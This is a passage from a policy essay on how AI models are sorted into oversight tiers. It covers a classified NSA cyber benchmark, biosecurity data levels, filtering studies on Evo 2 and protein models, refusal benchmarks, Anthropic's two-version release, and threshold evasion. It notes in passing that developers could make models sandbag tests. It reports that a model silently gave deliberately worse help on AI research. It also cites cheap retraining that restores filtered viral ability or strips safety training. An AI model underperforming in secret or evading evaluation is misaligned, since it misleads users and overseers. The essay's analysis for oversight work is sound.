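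The first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets that score. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, but none of them can veto the decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

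The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. During that time, the developer and the government jointly choose those partners, who get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might need such help.

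Designating a model for the top tier is meant to give defenders access to it first, on the assumption that attackers will eventually have something similar, whereas marking a document Top Secret reduces the number of people who can read it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence or permit to release a model.

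A test of hacking ability can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But the order covers only that hazard, so it would not apply to a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three other ways to miss a dangerous model: major developers could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem.

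The table shows how Wren and Osprey fare under all four tests.

| Test | Wren (3 × 10²⁵) | Osprey (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU classes of use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| EU compute presumption | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Below the revenue line for large developers |
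| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown without the classified test | Unknown without the classified test |

If Wren's developer had trained it mainly to find software flaws and Osprey had been built for translation, the NSA might designate Wren but not Osprey, the reverse of California's result. Both results would be correct under their respective rules. California uses scale as its criterion because scale usually brings many abilities at once, while the NSA assesses one specific ability.

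### The framework that officials didn't publish

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished its AI framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself, though unclassified, would not be made public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day, officials gave an overview to staff from those three companies and from Meta, Nvidia and others. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes *Wired*'s account of the meeting. According to that account, developers can submit a model up to 30 days before public release, and the government will test its cyber capabilities and share it with agencies and trusted companies. The timing in the order is slightly different, because the 30 days run until the model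 goes to other trusted partners, which could be well before public release. Without the document, outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the timing or reporters simplified it.

The US review of frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they are made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tight restrictions, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Techdirt. Several of these companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, and executives argued that such models were good for American innovation.

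The exemption for open models is hard to defend as a way of sorting models by hazard. A company that keeps its model's weights private can block a user or tighten a filter after release. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do neither, and anyone with some skill can train away its refusals. If two models had identical hacking scores, there would be more reason to review the open one before release. The argument for the exemption has to rest on other grounds, such as the value of open models to researchers and small firms, or the fear that customers will turn to Chinese ones.

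In August, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit organisation, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the unpublished framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the organisation sued four federal offices on 1 September to enforce the request. The law lets agencies withhold properly classified information, but that exemption can't cover a document the government says is unclassified, so officials would need another reason to withhold one.

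A letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of the review, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

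### The limits of June 2026

The administration acted against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, before the classified threshold was due. The Congressional Research Service describes one of these actions as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It contrasts this with the order's voluntary approach and suggests that Congress consider how such actions might affect companies' compliance.

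An official who can make a company withdraw a model has considerable leverage when asking that company to submit its next one voluntarily. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims any licence. The June actions may be a better guide than the order's text to what will happen to a new model, but they give developers no threshold to aim for.

They also exposed doubts about the government's powers. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that followed the disclosure of an autonomous hack involving OpenAI models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the White House's recent clampdowns on both companies' models and argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model.

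### Should the threshold be secret?

Governments have a reasonable case for keeping these tests secret. A useful test of hacking ability might involve breaking into realistic copies of government networks or exploiting flaws that nobody has repaired. Publishing those tasks would help attackers, and would make the test less reliable once the tasks ended up in training data. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could also train its model to score just below it or to underperform deliberately during the test.

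These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret more than they justify keeping the standard secret. Anthropic has tested its models on unpublished genetic sequences and still told the public what its threshold means. The NSA could likewise keep its test networks classified while announcing that a model is covered if it can, for example, break into a well-defended company network without human help. Describing the standard publicly would give foreign governments a rough idea of what worries the United States, but they can already learn much of that from companies' own frameworks.

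US secrecy law publishes the standard for classifying documents, even though the documents themselves are hidden. Information is classified Secret if its disclosure could be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and researchers have used this standard to show that officials classify too much. Under Order 14409, the standard for designating AI models is hidden too. If the NSA designated one model and declined to designate a similar one three months later, an outsider couldn't tell whether the second model was weaker, the agency had raised the threshold, or someone had made an error.

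Developers who weren't invited to the briefing object on more practical grounds that a start-up with a model like Wren can't estimate whether it will be covered, so it can't plan a release date or tell investors about a possible delay. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this argument on behalf of smaller companies and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Order 14409 lets any developer ask the government about a particular model, but that helps only once the model exists or nearly does, and by then the company has spent most of the money. In its WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini says it expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking in which companies could comment on a draft threshold.

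Allen fears favouritism in these decisions, arguing that the administration has used regulatory power to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. A published standard wouldn't prevent favouritism, but it would make biased decisions easier to spot.

The other main objection concerns the NSA's double role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that an agency that both sets the standard and decides who meets it has nobody to catch its errors. The NSA also hacks foreign computers as part of its work, so it would be interested in using a powerful hacking model itself. That interest might make it eager to designate models or to keep some of their abilities secret.

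Liu proposes adding an outside assessor while preserving secrecy. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

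These assessors would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a benchmark that rewards memorised answers. They would be a weaker check on political mistakes, because the Pentagon funds the centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A company that suspected unfair treatment would still have no public standard to cite and no obvious place to appeal. Publishing a general description of the threshold would address this better, and could be combined with Liu's plan.

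### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the US proposal that borrows from nuclear facilities and biosafety levels, would replace secrecy with a published scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and test it against real incidents. These agencies know about different hazards, whereas the NSA's expertise is mainly in one. The proposal is unsigned, so its political support is hard to judge.

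The nuclear model is more exact than anything AI has. The Department of Energy places a facility in Category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences off the site, in Category 2 if they could be significant across the site, and in Category 3 if they would be significant only close by. For most facilities, engineers don't have to guess. A standard lists a threshold quantity for each radioactive isotope, worked out from the dose that a release could give to someone nearby. If a building holds a quantity *q* of each isotope and the threshold for that isotope is *T*, the building reaches the category when

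the sum of *q* / *T* over all isotopes ≥ 1

If a building holds 50% of the threshold quantity for one isotope and 60% of the threshold for another, its total is 1.1, so it reaches the category even though neither isotope would be enough alone.

This works because radiation dose gives every isotope a common unit. AI capabilities have no such unit, so if a model is half as good as an expert virologist and 60% as good as an expert hacker, the two scores can't be meaningfully added. Grading AI is more like assigning biosafety levels, where experts consider how an organism spreads, how ill it makes people and what the laboratory plans to do with it. Those levels are useful even though they rest on judgement. But biosafety experts had decades of infections to learn from, while AI has a growing record of cyber incidents and very little on weapons of mass destruction. Testing an AI scale against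 real incidents would therefore work best for hacking, which the government already tests for.

The proposal has stronger provisions for checking compliance. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development, but would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil liability for knowingly concealing a serious risk. Resident examiners might have noticed an error like the one in MORSECORP's security score within weeks.

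The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the Chinese standards body National Technical Committee 260, sorts risks by whether they arise within the technology, from its applications or from its wider effects. An appendix sets out principles for grading these risks.

### Other lines that Congress could draw

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September 2026. The bills set different criteria for which models they would cover.

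Some proposals would use the amount of compute used to train a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill has no revenue test, so it would cover Osprey but not Wren.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold based on the size of the potential harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk, but it determines which companies are covered by their compute, and only those companies must then consider disasters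 of that size. If harm is the trigger, somebody must estimate what a model could do before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the developer will usually make that estimate first.

Another idea does without tiers. Senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September. Lawyers call such an obligation a duty of care. In US negligence law, a well-known test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge treats a precaution as reasonable if

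*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. The same comparison of cost with expected damage favours strict safeguards when a company can't rule out a catastrophic capability.

The duty rises smoothly with the danger, so no developer gains by staying just under a threshold. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards explains the drawback. A court or official must work out *P* and *L* for each model, and for a new kind of attack nobody knows *P* to within a factor of ten. A company can look up its training compute in an afternoon, but it might not learn whether its precautions were reasonable until after an accident.

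Congress had not settled on any of these by autumn. Gold reported in September that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

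The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as the threshold it picks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that one proposed federal framework relied on measurements that don't exist. Experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control, for AI that improves itself, or even for cyber and weapons capabilities. Under the framework, a federal centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The institute expects that work to take several years, but a bill cancelling state laws would do so as soon as it took effect. If Congress cancelled those laws first, Osprey's developer would lose even its basic duties in California before the federal test meant to replace them was ready.

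## Can oversight grade training data or access instead of whole models?

Companies and governments mostly assign a tier to a whole model, and that tier applies to everything the model can do and everyone who uses it. They could also act earlier, by restricting the most hazardous training data, or later, by limiting what each user can get from a finished model. Data rules have precedents for both. Hospitals lock up sensitive records, and they show a receptionist less of a patient's file than they show a surgeon. The most detailed AI proposals of this kind concern biology, where specialised models can be too small to reach any compute threshold.

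### Five levels for data about viruses

The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) of Bloomfield and colleagues rank data by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing that the higher levels cover | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
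| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | The same, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand | The same, plus facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

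Most biological data would stay in BDL-0. Much of the data in the top levels links a virus's genes to its behaviour, which scientists usually have to measure in costly experiments. Researchers using top-level data would work in secure environments like those used for medical records. These environments would stop them from removing the raw weights of any model they trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights could contain much of the same information.

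The scheme covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, explains that removing information already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work. But scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. A project's lead scientist would propose a level for the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the proposal by a fixed deadline.

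The rules would bind scientists with government grants and also private companies, which US biosafety guidelines mostly don't cover. A dataset would therefore keep its level whoever held it, which avoids HIPAA's main gap.

### Does withholding data weaken a model?

Some developers have already chosen to leave viral data out of training. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and according to ScienceBlog, the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving those viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note that this made the model substantially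 worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

Anyone can download both models and train them further, so the exclusion might not last. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that harm people. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next letter of a sequence. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed evenly among DNA's four letters would score 4.

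The extra training lowered median perplexity from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viral genomes held back from training. A control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.55. Black and colleagues also asked the models to pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although none of the models had seen that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59, against 0.8 for a specialised tool. The extra training therefore restored only a little ability. The researchers had no version of Evo 2 trained with the viral data from the start, so they couldn't tell how much excluding the data had weakened the model.

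Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for proteins. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Leaving out viral proteins lowered the largest model's average score on them by 0.124 and barely changed its score on other proteins.

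Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Going from the smallest to the largest model raised the viral score by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, so the filtered models got about 36% of the benefit of scale for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

However, further training on the filtered-out proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.5% of the original training, which by the usual estimate took 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹), or about 5.7 × 10²¹. The original training was itself about 1,800 times smaller than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a rule based on that compute threshold would cover neither the model nor the further training.

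The $80 doesn't include the cost of finding the data, which is low for viral proteins because most of the relevant data are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open model but doesn't block them. Coding agents could also do much of the retraining for someone who lacks the skill. This is an argument for controlling the data themselves, because leaving data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download them. But Bloomfield and colleagues would leave existing data public, so their levels could only hold back abilities that depend on data nobody has published yet.

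The experiments also provide little evidence about the highest tiers. They withheld genetic and protein sequences, which belong in BDL-1. The strictest safeguards would apply mainly to measurements of how viruses behave, and none of these studies trained matched models with and without such measurements.

### Learning from the data that remain

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data about a subject to become good at it. They point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can generalise widely from large amounts of less restricted data, the levels would need to be revised. Data law has the same problem with shopping receipts, which can reveal an illness without containing any health records.

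The evidence so far is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some groups of viruses from the training data, a mid-sized model got worse mainly at the families they had removed, which suggests that it couldn't easily make up for the missing data using other families. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that models could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as across species within the same genus. These findings are compatible because species in a genus are more closely related than families are. If a board restricted data species by species, models could probably still recover some of what was withheld, while restricting whole families would cover more harmless research.

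Training on permitted data can also directly restore some of the capability that filtering removes. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which their filter allowed. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

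BDL-1 may also be too broad. Most of the drop in performance from filtering came from one family of viruses, and scores for some other families barely changed. Restricting data on those families might burden scientists without making models of this kind much less capable. The researchers trained each model only once and tested a single design, which is relatively weak on viruses, so a board would need evidence from better models before exempting any family.

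### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine developers were using such results before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March. The post is sympathetic to the proposal but suggests that much of this research would have fallen in BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

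Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed an exemption for outbreaks. In a companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), they suggest that expert panels could grant such exemptions. But according to the blog post, a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had convened. Moderna and US government scientists settled the genetic sequence for their vaccine on 13 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, so an exemption tied to that declaration would have come 17 days after the sequence was settled.

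The genome alone would have been in BDL-1, where the controls are fairly light. The GISAID database, which already requires users to register and agree to its terms, became a main route for sharing coronavirus genomes during the pandemic, so registration is compatible with fast sharing. The worse delays would have come at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where researchers need approval for each use and must work inside a secure environment.

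An exemption for the outbreak's pathogen would also not cover research on related pathogens. The COVID-19 vaccine drew on years of work on other coronaviruses. Specialists might already have had approval to use restricted data from that work, but many laboratories began studying coronaviruses for the first time in 2020 and would have had to apply for it.

The right of appeal that Bloomfield and colleagues propose could correct an unfair decision about one dataset, but it wouldn't help much here because even a laboratory that won could lose a month waiting. Their guaranteed deadlines would help more if they were much shorter in an emergency. An automatic exemption would be faster still. Restrictions could lapse when a health agency reports sustained spread between people, and a panel could restore them for later data. But nobody can recall data from the open web, as Axios pointed out, so a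 false alarm would permanently release information about a dangerous virus.

### Different access to the same model

Restricting access to a finished model doesn't require knowing which data taught it a dangerous skill. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to combine the two approaches, using a technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model during training. The developer can then offer the complete model to trusted users and a version without that part to everyone else.

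NTI's proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), grades the conditions of use and leaves the model unchanged. It divides tools into four risk levels. The checks on users depend on the tool's level and on whether they download the model or send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the host's computers.

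| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

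Above Level 1, offering a model through an API lowers the required checks by one step. The host keeps control of the model, which a developer loses when people download it, and can notice strange patterns of requests. APIs can also widen access, because a scientist at a small university may lack the computers or expertise to run a large model.

The lightest check confirms an email address and a link to a relevant institution. For access that requires a reason, the host might check a government ID and look for publications or other signs that the person works in science. The strictest check adds evidence of a particular project, such as a grant, or a conversation with a colleague who knows about it.

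Carter and Butchello based their framework on interviews and a workshop, where participants raised several concerns. Small academic groups with high staff turnover might struggle to keep even the lightest checks running for years. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Having a person review unusual applications would make the checks fairer, but also slower and more expensive.

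Toh and Jain extend the same principle to AI in general. They represent the breadth of access as a number *X*, from 0 when nobody can use a system to 1 when anyone can download it anonymously. If *R*(*X*) is the expected harm at that breadth and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the most a regulator will tolerate, then

permitted access = the largest *X* for which *R*(*X*) ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub>

Expected harm depends on the system's capability, its autonomy, the field where people use it and how much control the operator keeps. Wider access weakens that control. The formula is a clear statement of the aim, but a regulator can't apply it directly because nobody can yet calculate *R*.

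Toh and Jain treat autonomy more practically. They rank systems from 0, for those that only answer prompts, to 4, for those that can acquire resources or start other agents. A system at level 3 or 4 moves towards the most restricted tier even if its other abilities are modest. Access rules need some measure of autonomy like this because checking the user reveals little about what an agent will do during hours of unsupervised work.

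Toh and Jain would also keep the weights of all Tier 3 models off the internet. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. They accept that withholding the weights would concentrate the strongest AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

### Sorting questions instead of models

A biologist with a legitimate reason to use a powerful model doesn't need its help with everything, so the BioTIER benchmark of Marshall and colleagues sorts questions by who should get an answer. Of its 398 hazardous questions, 249 could contribute to a catastrophe, and models should refuse them for almost everyone. The other 149 are about dual-use research, and models should answer them only for verified scientists. Many of the benchmark's 144 harmless questions are close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous.

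Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models as an ordinary user would. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the hazardous questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as virology.

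Filtering can improve without blocking many more harmless questions. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of hazardous questions, up from 45.5% in May, while its refusals of harmless ones changed little. GPT-5.5's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A regulator that approved a model based on its refusals would have to keep testing it, since safeguards can change within weeks under the same model name.

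The benchmark records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone cause harm. It also doesn't test jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Because every question appeared to come from an ordinary user, the results don't show whether companies can safely give verified scientists more access. Marshall and colleagues warn that people could share or fake credentials, and that checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intentions.

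Strict filters on one model also do little about the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed ones, so their answers may be less useful, but the gap in refusals limits what any one company's access rules can achieve.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

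Anthropic tried several forms of graded access in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking skills to secure their own software. Restricting the whole model kept those skills from most attackers, but it also prevented other people from using the model for ordinary tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

In June, Anthropic separated the two groups by releasing one model in two versions, and it did so again with the 5.1 models in September. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

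Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If a request seems to involve certain kinds of hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handles it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers can choose to have these requests refused instead, and users see a message when the weaker model takes over.

The classifiers let a novelist and a hospital's security team use the same weights under different conditions. If Anthropic had graded Fable 5 as a whole by its most dangerous skill, it would have had to withhold the model from the public or accept the risk of releasing everything. The underlying model is just as hazardous with the classifiers, but the risk is lower because fewer people can reach its most dangerous abilities. Flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, so a student whose harmless question sets off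 a classifier still gets an answer.

Professional biologists had a worse experience. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic made the biology filter much less sensitive in August, but according to its help page, it still does not recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. The filters still catch a large fraction of dual-use questions, including questions about drug design, one of the most valuable uses of AI in biology.

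False alarms are hard to avoid when malicious requests are rare. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. A filter that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 1,100 for each malicious one it catches. If half of those harmless requests come from scientists whose identity the company has checked, exempting those scientists would halve the false alarms. But a criminal who stole one of their accounts could then get past the filter.

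Anthropic offers biologists such an exemption through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs describes as invite-only. A qualified scientist without an invitation has to use the restricted version, the kind of unfairness that worried NTI's interviewees. Published criteria and a way to apply would help, though Anthropic would need more staff to check the applications.

According to Silicon Canals, Fable 5 at launch silently gave worse help when it detected work on developing frontier language models. A biologist who sees a message about a restriction can rephrase the question or look for another tool. An AI researcher who doesn't know about the restriction can't appeal against it, and may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best the model can do.

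Graded access also can't replace a whole-model grade in protecting against theft. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and could run it without the classifiers. The security of the weights therefore has to match the most dangerous thing the model can do, even if almost all of its users only want help with harmless tasks.

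## How can a hazardous model end up in too low a tier?

A hazardous model can end up in too low a tier if its developer keeps it just under a threshold or chooses the wrong class for it, or if tests understate its abilities. Economists have measured how employers dodge thresholds in labour law. For AI, most of the literature consists of warnings about what developers could do, with few documented cases.

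### French firms with 49 employees

In the 1990s and 2000s, French labour law was much stricter for firms with 50 or more employees. These firms had to set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to measure how firms responded.

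Their method relies on a regularity in firm sizes. Normally the number of firms with *n* employees falls smoothly as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to *n*^(−β) for some constant β, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. In France, the line has a bulge that starts at about 46 employees and peaks at 49. Just above 50, there are fewer firms than the line predicts, and then the line resumes at a lower level. US firms show no such bulge.

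The bulge and valley come from firms that stayed small to avoid the rules. The lower line comes from larger firms that accepted the rules but hired fewer people because each one cost more. From these shifts, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. If a firm would otherwise employ *n* people at an average cost of *w*, it stays at 49 when

extra profit from growing < 0.023 × *w* × *n*

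For a firm that wants 60 employees at €40,000 each, the right-hand side is €55,200 a year. It will stop at 49 unless the eleven extra workers would add more than that to its profit.

The cost estimate depends heavily on the economic model. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* fits the same jump at 50 employees with a one-off cost equal to about a year's average salary and a payroll tax of only 0.04%. Bunching is therefore good evidence that a threshold changes what firms do or report, but weaker evidence of how burdensome the rules are.

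Much of the bulge may also come from firms under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the sizes firms declared on their tax forms with sizes rebuilt from social security records, which list every employee and are hard to falsify. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the rebuilt figures. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50% to about 70% near the threshold.

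The false figures seem to have let firms avoid setting up works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but not at an actual size of 50. Firms that understated their size faced practically no penalty.

To stay under a compute threshold, an AI developer could train a smaller model, which would probably be less capable, or it could simply report less compute than it used, which would leave the hazard unchanged.

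### Is there a bulge below 10²⁵?

No one seems to have published a similar test for training compute near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and there may be too few models for one. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶.

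Researchers would also need reliable figures. The French study of false declarations was possible because a second set of records existed, but AI has no equivalent. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

The leading companies have little reason to stop just below a threshold. Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a company that held its models at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall behind by another factor of four each year. Smaller developers are more likely to stay just below a threshold, because a testing programme is a large expense for them and a slightly weaker model may sell just as well.

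The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a developer to estimate compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a training run that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. If reports began to cluster just below the 10²⁵ threshold, optimistic estimates could be the cause, much as in the French tax data.

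### Training a small model on a large one's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student picks up some of the teacher's ability without repeating all of its training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also cite Orca, a model that used about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers. They caution that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure how much compute distillation saves. A student that uses a tenth of its teacher's compute may also match the teacher on only some tasks.

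The EU guidelines count only part of this work towards the student's total.

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning of the model | Training of the teacher model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training of any existing weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Safety tests and failed experiments |

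Suppose a developer trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, which adds 10²⁴ operations at roughly two per parameter per token. The student's total is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶.

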